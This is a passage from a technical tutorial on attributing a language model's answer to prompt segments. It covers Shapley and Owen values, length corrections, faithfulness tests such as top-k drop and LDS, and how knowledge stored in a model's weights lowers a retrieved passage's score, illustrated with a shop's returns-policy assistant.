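The same corrections can be applied to the Shapley values from the removal runs, which were 13 for the instructions, 17 for the passage and 12 for the history. Density is a segment's score divided by its number of tokens, and here it is easiest to read per 100 tokens: 10.8 for the instructions, 2.8 for the passage and 0.8 for the history. The shares are:

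| Basis | Instructions | Passage | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| Score divided by the square root of length | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Density | 75% | 20% | 6% |

The passage has the highest total score, but the instructions rank first after either correction. Auditors usually want to know which segment did most to make the reply probable, and the total shows this. Density shows which segment had the most effect for its length, which matters to engineers who pay per token or are running out of room in the prompt.

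Density is an average, so it doesn't show what would happen if the shop shortened a segment. Most of the passage's 17 may come from the one sentence with the 30-day limit, in which case the shop could cut hundreds of tokens with little effect. The history's low density makes it a good place to look for tokens to cut, but the shop would still have to remove parts of it and measure the result.

The square-root shares are harder to justify here because the argument for them concerns errors that build up over a sum of many token scores, whereas these Shapley values come from removing whole segments. The total and the density are enough for removal scores.

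### Signed and absolute scores

Gradient methods can give some tokens negative scores, which may cancel out positive scores in the same segment. Suppose the returns policy also said that customers can't return opened headphones. For the target "you can still return them", the token scores might add up to 3.0 in the sentence with the 30-day limit and −2.5 in the sentence about opened headphones. The signed total is 0.5, so the passage appears to matter very little, but the absolute total of 5.5 shows that the model responded strongly to both sentences.

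The signed total estimates the passage's net effect, and the absolute total estimates how much influence it had in either direction. An absolute total also depends on the size of the units. Scoring the two sentences as one unit would give an absolute score of 0.5.

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, combined an absolute score with a measure of direction. They wanted to find the parts of a model's written reasoning that are most useful for training other models. They calculated integrated gradients for the correct answer and gave each segment of the reasoning two numbers, where s₁ to s_N are its token scores:

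strength = Σ |sᵢ| / √N

direction consistency = |Σ sᵢ| / Σ |sᵢ|

Consistency is 1 when all the tokens' values have the same sign and 0 when they sum to zero. If all the tokens within each of the two policy sentences had the same sign, the passage's consistency would be 0.5 / 5.5, or 0.09. The researchers used absolute values because the opening segments of a solution often had a negative total, even though the later reasoning depended on them.

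They kept the strongest segments, up to 70% of the total strength, and dropped any with a consistency above 0.8, which they considered a sign of shallow reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on the selected segments averaged 46.9% on six benchmarks with greedy decoding, compared with 44.8% for a model trained on the full text. Without the consistency filter, accuracy was the same but the answers were 9% longer. The selection was useful for training, but these results don't directly test whether strength measures influence correctly. In a prompt, high consistency doesn't suggest a problem, since a good returns policy should push consistently toward the right answer.

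Wang, Liu and Ren also tried a plain sum, which worked about as well, and the mean of the top 20% of tokens. They chose to divide absolute scores by the square root of segment length to reduce the bias toward long segments. The selected segments still made up 33% of all segments and 45% of the tokens. The researchers attribute this to unimportant segments often being repetitions or unfinished thoughts, but part of the difference could also come from remaining length bias.

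In *Attribution and Alignment*, Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) studied how three language models processed transcribed conversations. They used DeepLIFT to score the nine utterances before each target utterance, and scored speaker labels such as "A:" separately from the words. They added up the positive and negative token scores in each utterance, divided the totals by the largest absolute total, and subtracted the mean. They did not combine the numbers in a token's embedding by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a common method, because it would have hidden negative effects.

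The resulting relative score shows whether an utterance contributed more or less than the average for that conversation. In the returns example, 13, 17 and 12 become −0.06, 0.18 and −0.12. The negative scores mean that the instructions and the history contributed less than average, not that they made the reply less probable. The scores always add up to zero, so they can't be used as shares. Like shares, they don't show the size of the original effects.

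Molnar and colleagues didn't correct for length, although the utterances in their telephone conversations averaged 14.6 words with a standard deviation of 19. They found that models trained further on these conversations gave higher scores to recent utterances, especially those by the other speaker. They found no such clear trend in a second set of conversations, in which one person guided another along a route on a map.

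### When percentages mislead

Negative scores distort shares most when they bring the total close to zero. Suppose three segments score 5, −4 and −0.9. The total is 0.1, so their shares are 5,000%, −4,000% and −900%. If the last score changes by only 0.2, to −1.1, the total becomes −0.1 and every share changes sign, to −5,000%, 4,000% and 1,100%.

Dividing each absolute score by the sum of the absolute scores gives more stable figures, in this case 51%, 40% and 9%. Each figure is a segment's share of the total influence, whether it supported or opposed the reply. The figures are not shares of the gain in log-probability, which was only 0.1. A reader who sees them without the signs would assume that all three segments supported the reply. With scores like these, printing the scores without percentages is clearer.

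Positive and negative effects can also cancel within a single Shapley value, because a segment may help in some combinations and hurt in others. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the Shapley value and related measures, gives an example with three inputs. The result is 1 if the first input is present alone or if the other two are present without it, and 0 for every other combination. All three Shapley values are zero, even though each input changes the result in some combinations. An investigator would conclude from the scores alone that no input mattered, but would see the pattern in a table of all eight gains.

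### How the division into segments changes the shares

Shares also depend on where the investigator divides the prompt. Suppose the passage and the history contain the same fact, either one is enough for the full gain of 20, and no other part of the prompt contributes. The Shapley value gives each 10, or 50%.

Suppose the investigator splits the history into two turns, each of which states the fact. Whichever of the three units joins first adds 20, and the other two add nothing. Each unit joins first in a third of the orders, so each gets 6.7. The two turns together get 13.3, so the history's share rises from 50% to 67%, although the prompt and the model's behavior haven't changed. If ten turns repeated the fact, the history would get 91%.

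*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes the same effect in a proposal for paying publishers whose articles contribute to AI answers. Under one of its payment rules, publishers that supply the same information get credit for it only in the orderings where they come first.

Splitting a segment can raise its total share even without redundancy. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers two data providers whose data are valuable only together, so each gets half the credit. If one provider registers its data under two names, and all three parts are necessary, each part gets a third and that provider's total rises to two thirds. The paper proves that no rule can both give exact Shapley credit to the registered names and prevent providers from gaining this way.

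The same arithmetic applies when an investigator divides a history into turns, even with no intention to cheat. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different divisions of the same input. How the input is divided can also affect practical results. When Wang, Liu and Ren used a different list of words to mark where segments began, the average number of segments rose from 22.5 to 33.5. The accuracy of the model trained on the selected segments rose from 46.9% to 51.5% with greedy decoding but barely changed with random sampling.

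### Dividing among groups first

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, prevents a segment from gaining credit when an investigator divides it into smaller units. It is calculated like the Shapley value, except that it uses only the orders in which the members of each group join one after another. In the example, the passage is one group and the two history turns are another. This leaves four of the six possible orders:

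| Order of joining | Passage | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, first turn, second turn | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage, second turn, first turn | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| First turn, second turn, passage | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Second turn, first turn, passage | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average (Owen value) | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The two excluded orders are those in which the passage joins between the turns. The history gets 10 in total, as it did before the split, because the Owen values in a group always add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single unit. If the shop scored every turn of its history this way, their values would still add up to 12.

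For m groups, and a unit k whose own group contains g units, the general formula is:

Owen value of k = Σ Σ [|T|! × (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] × [|R|! × (g − |R| − 1)! / g!] × [v(T, R and k) − v(T and R)]

The first sum covers every selection T of the other groups, with each selected group included as a whole. The second covers every selection R of the other units in k's own group. The two fractions are the weights from the Shapley formula, applied once between groups and once within k's group.

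The restriction also reduces the number of runs when several segments have many parts. If the shop divided its passage into ten paragraphs and its history into ten turns, and kept the instructions whole, exact Shapley values would require more than two million combinations, while Owen values would require 8,184. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Owen values to reduce the number of queries to a reward model when scoring parts of a text.

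Treating each group as one unit would take only eight runs, but it wouldn't show which turn of the history mattered. Naudot and colleagues compare this approach with the Owen value using a fraud detector, where an unexpected location, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN all suggest that a stranger has logged in. Scoring the three signals as one unit shows how much they contributed together, while the Owen value also divides that credit among them. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) also recommends the Owen value for grouped inputs. In one of its examples, the Owen value gave a group much more weight than two methods that ignored the grouping did.

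The Owen value still depends on the choice of groups. The passage gets 10 and each turn gets 5, even though all three contain the same fact, because the calculation treats the history as one source. That is reasonable if the shop will keep or drop the history as a whole. If it selects earlier turns individually, as it does passages, each turn should be its own group, and the correct shares are then 33% each.

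### Reporting totals and densities together

A report can avoid most of these problems by giving the length, the total score and the density of each segment in one table:

| Segment | Tokens | Shapley value | Share of total | Score per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 120 | 13 | 31% | 10.8 |
| Passage | 600 | 17 | 40% | 2.8 |
| History | 1,500 | 12 | 29% | 0.8 |
| All three | 2,220 | 42 | 100% | 1.9 |

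Only the total scores appear as percentages, because only they add up to a real quantity, the gain of 42. The instructions' density share of 75% doesn't correspond to three quarters of any effect on the reply. Densities are easier to interpret in their own units, compared with the average of 1.9 for all three segments.

The text with the table should state the target, how the investigator divided the prompt and, for token-level methods, the rule for combining scores. The table should show negative scores with their sign and omit percentages when the total is close to zero. To break a segment down further, the investigator can list the Owen values of its parts below it, which add up to the segment's figure in the table. For token-level scores, it is useful to add a column for the mean of the top five tokens, because a segment with a high total and a low top-five mean may have a large share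 only because it is long.

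## Checking that the scores predict what the model does

Attribution scores can look plausible and still be wrong. An investigator tests them by using them to predict how the model will respond to an altered prompt, then running that prompt and comparing the response with the prediction.

### Two standard tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with two tests that later comparisons also use. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much less probable the target becomes without the k highest-scoring segments:

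top-k drop = log P(Y | full prompt) − log P(Y | prompt without the k highest-scoring segments)

A larger drop means that the method found more influential segments. In the returns example, when k is 1, leave-one-out ranks the instructions first, and removing them gives a drop of 16. The Shapley value and the segment-alone score both rank the passage first, and removing it gives a drop of 10. No method can beat leave-one-out when k is 1, because leave-one-out ranks segments by the same drop that the test measures. When k is 2, the segment-alone score gives the largest drop of the three methods. It selects the passage and the history, for a drop of 32, while the other two select the instructions and the passage, for a drop of 22.

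The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random combinations of segments. For each combination, the investigator adds up the scores of the segments still in the prompt and treats the sum as a prediction. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the target's actual probabilities. With m combinations and no ties, the formula is:

LDS = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / [m × (m² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a combination's predicted rank and its actual rank. The table shows the calculation when the Shapley values are 13 for the instructions (I), 17 for the passage (K) and 12 for the history (H). It uses gains in log-probability, which put the combinations in the same order as the probabilities.

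| Segments kept | Actual gain (rank) | Sum of scores (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 |
| I | 10 (2) | 13 (3) | 1 |
| H | 20 (3) | 12 (2) | 1 |
| K | 24 (4) | 17 (4) | 0 |
| K and H | 26 (5) | 29 (6) | 1 |
| I and H | 32 (6) | 25 (5) | 1 |
| I and K | 38 (7) | 30 (7) | 0 |
| I, K and H | 42 (8) | 42 (8) | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4, so the LDS is 1 − 24/504, or 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.93 for the segment-alone scores and 0.86 for leave-one-out. Each of the three scores therefore does best on one of the three tests.

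A high LDS doesn't confirm the shares, because the LDS depends only on the order of the sums. The segment-alone scores have almost as high an LDS as the Shapley values, although they give the instructions a 19% share instead of 31%. The investigator should therefore also compare the sizes of the predicted and actual changes.

### Four methods compared

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, published in July 2026, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller applied both tests to four methods. They used three models and three datasets: TyDi QA, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA, and CNN/DailyMail, which has news articles to summarize. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

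| Method | LDS, TyDi QA | LDS, HotpotQA | LDS, CNN/DailyMail | Top-1 drop, TyDi QA | Top-1 drop, HotpotQA | Top-1 drop, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 64.2 | 41.7 | 52.8 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 52.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 42.8 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 11.2 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

The methods ranked in this order by LDS for Llama-3-8B. ContextCite also had the highest LDS on all three datasets with the other two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. TokenShapley always had the lowest, between 0.11 and 0.56. AttriBoT did best on the top-1 drop in all six comparisons with the Qwen models.

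ContextCite's lead over AttriBoT on the top-1 drop for Llama-3-8B is odd, because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and no method can beat exact leave-one-out on that test. Either the approximation often missed the most influential segment, or the two methods ran under different conditions. The tests can also rank methods in opposite orders. For Qwen3-8B on TyDi QA, TokenShapley had a lower LDS than ContextCite (0.56 compared with 0.96), but removing TokenShapley's top five segments caused a larger drop (140 compared with 120).

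Trinh and colleagues point out that both tests favor methods that work by removing text. AttriBoT estimates the top-1 drop itself. ContextCite fits its scores to the effects of random removals, and the LDS measures how well scores predict those effects. AT2 has a similar advantage, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the effects of removals and then evaluated it on removals. TokenShapley, by contrast, never removes text from the model's prompt.

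This advantage is fair if the investigator wants to know what happens when segments are missing. But if removing them makes the model behave abnormally, the scores and the test contain the same distortion, so the test can't reveal it.

Trinh and colleagues also measured whether the model answered correctly, which doesn't depend on the probability of one exact wording. They calculated how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remained with only the top segments, and how much was lost without them. On a set of cybersecurity questions, Qwen3-8B kept 86% of the gain with only TracLLM's top segment and lost 44% without it. The figures for ContextCite's top segment were 53% and 21%, although ContextCite had the higher LDS on the other datasets. These measures still involve removing text, but a method scores well on them more by finding useful evidence than by predicting small changes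 in probability.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts this approach for models that don't reveal probabilities. A separate model judges whether the text generated from an altered prompt still implies the original sentence.

### When the test prompts are unnatural

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altering a test prompt makes it unnatural. They altered the words that three attribution methods selected as most important in short movie reviews, and counted an altered review as unnatural if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, 20% to 81% of the reviews became unnatural when the researchers deleted the words, and 93% to 99%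 did when they replaced the words with a mask token. When another model rewrote the words fluently, 1% to 11% did.

A version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the reviews was much less sensitive, with at most 2.3% unnatural under any replacement, so the distortion depends on both the model and the edit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also found that the ranking of attribution methods stayed consistent across rewriting models but changed considerably with other kinds of replacement.

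Their alternative test masks the 10% of words with the highest scores and has a second model fill the gaps with text intended to change the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half of the words. The better the scores, the fewer words they should have to mask. With one rewriting model, they had to mask an average of 33.5% of the words to change the fine-tuned Gemma's prediction when they ranked words by a simple gradient score, and 44.6% when they picked words at random. The average for integrated gradients was 45.7%, no better than chance, but the researchers used only five points along the path, which may have been too few.

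More recent work still uses unnatural replacements. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE by overwriting prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, which models seldom see repeated in the middle of a prompt. Results can also depend on whether the test deletes or inserts words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a scoring method that ranked second with a Llama model when the test deleted words in order of importance, but did slightly worse when it inserted them. The researchers explain that the method gives many words similar scores, so a little noise can change their order.

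*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effects of changes to the input and the model's training prepared it for those changes. By this standard, removing the shop's dialogue history is a better test than deleting words from its policy, since models are often trained on conversations with no earlier turns.

### Planted facts

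An investigator can test a method without removing parts of the prompt by planting a fact whose source is known. The shop could invent a returns code, such as "RX-417", put it in the passage and ask the assistant for it. The model couldn't have learned the code in training, so a good method should give the passage most of the credit for the code in the answer. The investigator should then repeat the test, once with the code in the instructions and once with it in the history, because a method that always favors the passage would pass only the first test.

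Tests that use planted text need to confirm that it caused the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents and found that ContextCite ranked them first more than 95% of the time. In one of the misses, the model had refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester's death. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite was probably right to rank that sentence above it.

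Two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples, so one miss changed the result by about five percentage points. Planted facts also test whether a method finds the right source, but not whether it divides credit correctly among several. Putting the same code in two segments can at least show how the method handles redundancy.

### Swapping content and predicting the answer

In a swap test, the investigator changes a fact in the prompt and predicts the new answer. If the scores attribute "30 days" mainly to the passage, changing the passage's limit to 14 days should usually make the assistant say "14 days". If the assistant keeps saying "30 days", the history or knowledge stored in the model's weights may have more influence than the scores suggest. The history still contains the old limit, so the investigator should also change the limit only in the history, and then in both places.

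Models can change their answers after almost any edit, so the effect of swapping part of a prompt needs to be compared with the effect of rewording it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.9% of the model's answers changed. Paraphrasing the questions changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without that comparison, gender would have seemed to have a substantial effect.

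To address this, they compare each swap with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same proportion of tokens. When they applied this method to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method can detect real effects, since it showed clear gender bias in a separate test on guessing people's occupations from biographies.

Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, because counting changed answers misses a drop in an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.85. For the shop, the probability of "14 days" is especially useful. A paraphrase might make the assistant's answer less certain, but there is no reason to expect it to make that number more likely.

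### Agreement between unlike methods

Agreement between two methods is more convincing when they work differently. ContextCite and leave-one-out both remove text, which can make the prompt unnatural and distort the scores from both. Attention scores come from the original prompt and have other weaknesses, such as attention sinks. If removal and attention both rank the same passage first, the ranking is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

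Attention scores and leave-one-out scores can disagree without either being wrong. When segments contain some of the same information, leave-one-out scores drop more than attention scores, so the investigator should also remove those segments together.

Both methods should score the same model, because removing a sentence can affect two models differently. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared these effects across pairs of models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The median agreement score was 0.451. Two closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models reached 0.826, but a 7-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only 0.561.

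### Stability under small changes

Scores should stay fairly stable when the investigator makes changes that ought not to matter. Three checks are useful:

- **Paraphrase.** Reword each segment without changing its meaning, then recalculate the scores. If the passage's share ranges from 37% to 44% and the instructions' share from 28% to 33%, the order is stable. If the ranges overlap, the report shouldn't claim a clear order.
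- **Segment order.** Put the history before the passage where the chat template allows it. Shapley values don't test for this, because their orders affect only the calculation.
- **Repeated sampling.** Generate several responses to the same prompt and score each one. Yang and colleagues used repeated responses to estimate how much answers vary by chance. A single response may happen to contain a phrase that strongly favors one segment.

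The method may still be accurate if reordering the segments changes the scores, because position can affect the model's behavior. The report should then give both results and state that the shares apply only to a particular order.

### Randomizing the model

Another test of a method is to apply it to a model whose learned knowledge has been destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, and also trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels. In both cases, an explanation that reflects what the model learned should change.

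Plain gradients passed the test, but a popular variation called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture even after the model's weights were randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its pictures looked similar before and after randomization, but the rankings of the signed scores were not correlated.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some methods failed this test because of the task. If an image contains only one object, the saliency maps for a trained and an untrained model may both reasonably highlight it. On tasks they built with several objects or partial objects, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed.

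Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise scores extremely well on the randomization test, because two unrelated noise patterns look different. They also showed that randomizing the upper layers leaves part of the model's behavior intact, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. Guided backpropagation did poorly on the test but outperformed several gradient methods when they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

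Randomization is useful for finding methods that ignore the model, but not for ranking the others. To apply it to a prompt, the investigator could calculate attention shares with an untrained copy of the model. If these resemble the trained model's shares, the trained model's shares may mostly reflect the lengths and positions of the segments.

### Theoretical limits

Even correctly calculated scores can't answer every question about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values). Linearity means that if a model adds separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

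A mathematical proof shows that such scores alone can't reliably show how the model responds to small changes in an input. In the worst case, using the scores to predict which of two ways the model will respond, such as whether its output rises or falls, is no better than guessing.

A score that satisfies completeness may not show whether a slight increase in an input will raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the input's score to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − 3x². But a slight increase from x = 1 raises the output of the first function and lowers that of the second.

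The theorem assumes that the input can take many values, that the baseline lies outside the range of small changes being studied, and that the possible models include sufficiently flexible functions. Neural networks usually satisfy the last condition. In experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients did better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

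Bilodeau and colleagues also get around the problem by running the model on the changes of interest. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect at least 90% of the cases where the model was sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms. The example assumed a limit on how quickly the model's output could change.

The theorem doesn't directly cover segments that are only ever present or absent, but it is a reason not to use the passage's score of 17 to predict what would happen if the shop edited one sentence. The shop should run the edited prompt instead.

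*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related result for models that predict from tables of data. An explanation counts as informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. Gradients fail this test if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP fails if the model could be any decision tree. Both can pass if the model is known to be simple enough. Gradients can also pass if the explanation stays valid for nearby inputs, which is a good reason to test scores on paraphrases.

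*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete across equally good models that rely on them differently. This matters when the shop changes models. If the passage and history contain the same rule, the old model may rely more on the passage and the new one more on the history, even if both answer equally well. The ranking would then have to change to stay faithful to the model in use.

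### A minimum set of checks

For a prompt with three or four segments, a careful report needs at least these checks:

1. Run all 8 or 16 combinations and print the gains. If the shares come from attention or gradients, calculate their top-k drop and LDS from these runs.
2. Repeat the runs with a second kind of replacement text, and report any change in the ranking.
3. Plant an invented fact in each segment in turn, and check that the scores identify the right one.
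4. Swap an important fact, predict the new answer, and compare the effect with that of a paraphrase of similar size.
5. Recalculate the scores for at least two paraphrases, one different segment order and several sampled responses.
6. Repeat the measurement on many prompts and give error bars.

For 100 prompts with three segments each, the original runs, a second kind of replacement, two paraphrases and one different order take 100 × 8 × 5 = 4,000 forward passes. The planted facts, swaps and extra responses require additional passes.

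Error bars should show how much the result varies between prompts. To compare two segments, the investigator should calculate the difference between their shares for each prompt and then average the differences. If s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of prompts, an approximate 95% interval is:

average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

Suppose the passage's share is 9 percentage points higher than the instructions' share on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 25 prompts, the interval runs from −3 to 21 points, so it is uncertain which share is larger on average. With 100 prompts, it runs from 3 to 15 points, so the passage's share is clearly larger on average.

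The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If many come from the same conversation, the investigator can instead use a bootstrap, drawing whole conversations at random with replacement and recalculating the average about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. If some prompts have total gains close to zero, their percentages can dominate the average, so averaging the scores first and then calculating the shares from those averages is safer.

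## Reading the share of retrieved knowledge

A retrieved passage can have a low share for several reasons. It may be irrelevant to the question, another part of the prompt may repeat it, the model may not have used it, or the model may have already learned the same information in training. An irrelevant passage suggests a fault in the search step. A relevant passage that the model didn't use suggests a fault in the model or its instructions. If the passage is repeated elsewhere in the prompt or the model had already learned its content, there may be no fault.

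### How in-weight knowledge lowers a score

Suppose the shop's prompt has no dialogue history, so only the passage contains the 30-day rule. The model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.05 without the passage and 0.90 with it, so the passage's leave-one-out score is 2.89. The shop then switches to a newer model that learned the policy from the shop's website during training. This model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.80 without the passage and 0.90 with it, so the score falls to 0.12. If the instructions score 0.1 with both models, the passage's share drops from 97% to 54%, although the passage is as relevant as before.

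In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller distinguish the contribution of a segment's text from that of the knowledge it carries. The text contributes if removing it changes the response, while the knowledge contributes if the model needs it to answer, whether it comes from the prompt or from the weights. Their example is a passage stating that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. A model that learned this in training gives the same answer without the passage, so the passage gets a low score. Software that discards low-scoring passages would delete the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

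Whether the low score is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend ContextCite to attribute a statement to no part of the prompt if the model drew it from training, so a low score is correct by that standard. Trinh and colleagues want a supporting passage to keep its score even after the model has learned the same fact, and a single score can't meet both aims in that case.

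### Teaching a model some of the passages

Trinh and colleagues tested how scores change when a model learns the content of its prompt. They used two collections of documents and multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. They fine-tuned (further trained) models on one collection but not the other.

For each question, they searched both collections for 500-token passages and had GPT-4o rate the top ten from each for relevance. They kept the best three from each collection, so every question had three passages seen in fine-tuning and three unseen. They shuffled the six passages, and GPT-4o joined them into a continuous document while preserving their content and source labels. The final set has 1,987 questions.

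The fine-tuning added knowledge. Accuracy without any passages rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, then scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, using each model before and after fine-tuning.

To compare the two rankings of the passages, they used rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list. With their setting, the formula is:

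agreement = 0.5 × A₁ + 0.25 × A₂ + 0.125 × A₃ + …

Here A₁ is 1 if both rankings put the same passage first and 0 otherwise, A₂ is the proportion of passages that the two top-two lists have in common, and so on. Identical rankings score 1. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
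| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These figures are even weaker than they look, because two random orders of six passages would have an average agreement of about 0.3. The new knowledge may not account for all of the change. Fine-tuning can alter a model in other ways, and some of the methods use random removals, which can change the order of passages with similar scores. Fine-tuning another copy of each model on unrelated text would help separate these causes.

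The sizes of the scores give more direct evidence. After fine-tuning, scores shifted downward for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the probability of the response. They changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of tokens. This pattern would be expected if knowledge stored in the model's weights makes the passages less necessary.

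Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate seen from unseen passages. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labeled a passage as unseen if it had at least an equal share of the total score, and as seen otherwise. For the other two methods, the label also depended on how well the model could produce the response without any passages. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Other cutoffs didn't help on the two smaller models, so a poorly chosen cutoff doesn't explain the failure.

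This test was especially difficult because the researchers used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages but the original model couldn't. Since the fine-tuned model already knew the answers, it didn't need the unseen passages any more than the seen ones. The result shows that low scores can't indicate where a model learned a fact, but scores may still distinguish known facts from unknown ones.

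Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for pretraining, the much larger first stage of training. Trinh and colleagues chose it because developers of major models don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't confirm which passages a model was trained on. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and ran three rounds on a narrow collection. In pretraining, a fact may appear once or thousands of times, possibly in many different wordings and long before training ends. The "unseen" passages were left out only of fine-tuning, and the original models may have learned some of their content earlier. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with other kinds of fine-tuning and other LoRA settings.

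### Runs that show why a share is low

An investigator can usually find the reason for a low share by comparing the answer to the full prompt with the answers in four other runs:

1. The question alone, to see whether the model already knows the answer.
2. The question with only the passage, to see whether the passage is enough.
3. Everything except the passage, to see whether the model needs it.
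4. The full prompt with the passage's key fact changed, to see whether the answer follows the passage.

Trinh and colleagues use the full prompt and the first three runs to define two measures. If A is the model's accuracy over a set of questions, the formulas are:

sufficiency = (A with only the passage − A with the question alone) / (A with the full prompt − A with the question alone)

necessity = (A with the full prompt − A without the passage) / (A with the full prompt − A with the question alone)

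Suppose accuracy is 40% with the question alone, 80% with the question and the passage, 85% with everything except the passage, and 90% with the full prompt. Sufficiency is (80 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.8, and necessity is (90 − 85)/(90 − 40), or 0.1. Adding only the passage to the question produces most of the gain in accuracy, but removing it from the full prompt loses little, because the rest of the prompt also produces most of that gain.

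The same formulas work for a single response if gains in log-probability replace accuracy. In the returns example, the total gain is 42. The passage's segment-alone score is 24, so its sufficiency is 24/42, or 0.57. Its leave-one-out score is 10, so its necessity is 10/42, or 0.24.

In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning recovered the entire gain from the six passages when it had only the three that TracLLM ranked highest. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other three could replace much of what the top three supplied. A necessity score alone would have understated the usefulness of the top three.

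Neither formula works well when the model already knows most of the answers. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B answered 96.8% of the questions correctly without passages, so passages could add at most 3.2 percentage points. Dividing by such a small gain gives unstable results, which makes the changed fact especially important.

The following table shows how to read the results when the full prompt produces the right answer. "Old" means the model repeats its original answer after the change, and "new" means it gives the altered answer.

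| Question alone | Only the passage | All but the passage | Fact changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | New | The model needs the passage and uses it |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Old or new | Another segment contains the same fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | New | The model needs the passage and another segment together |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Old | Another segment supplies the answer |
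| Right | Right | Right | New | The model knows the fact but follows the passage |
| Right | Right | Right | Old | The model keeps to what it knows, or to another copy in the prompt |

If the full prompt produces a wrong answer, the investigator should read the passage to find out whether the search step or the model failed. When swapping a fact in the passage, the investigator should also change any copies of it elsewhere in the prompt, as in other swap tests.

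A model given only the question may also answer correctly by guessing. Many shops allow returns within 30 days, so a model could give that figure without knowing this shop's policy. The investigator can check by asking about a less predictable detail of the same policy.

### Changing facts on a large scale

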